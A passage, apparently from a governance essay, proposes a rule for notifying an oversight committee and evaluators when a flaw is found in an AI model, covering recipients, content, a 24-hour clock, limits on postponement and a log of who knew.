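- **Recipient.** The rule should name people and their deputies, including at least one person outside management who can order a repair or restrict a model. At OpenAI that could be the committee's chair, who would no longer depend on what the corporation's directors happen to hear. An embedded evaluator should get the same notice at the same time, to check the rating.
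- **Content.** The notice should give the date of discovery, the planned repair date, the severity and who rated it, whether anyone has used the flaw, what protects users in the meantime, and how many people know. It should leave out the method and the affected component.
- **Clock.** Twenty-four hours from confirmation is feasible, because the EU's early warning asks manufacturers for a similarly short report in that time. Staff could postpone confirmation, so the clock should also start if a credible report is still unresolved after, say, three days. Cleared people should get the technical detail within a fixed time of asking, and everyone should get an update on the planned repair date whether or not the repair has worked.
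- **Extension.** Nobody should be able to postpone the limited notice. If technical detail has to wait, for example during an investigation of an insider, the committee's chair should decide, and the managers responsible for the repair should not. As with a CSIRT that holds back a report, the delay needs a written reason and an end date.
- **Record of who knew.** Someone outside the repair team, such as the company secretary, should log who learned of the flaw, when, and in how much detail, along with any request for more and the answer. The log needs no technical information. It would help to trace a leak, and new directors could see which repairs their predecessors had been waiting for. For the summer of 2026, it would have shown whether anyone told OpenAI's committee about the alert of 27 June.
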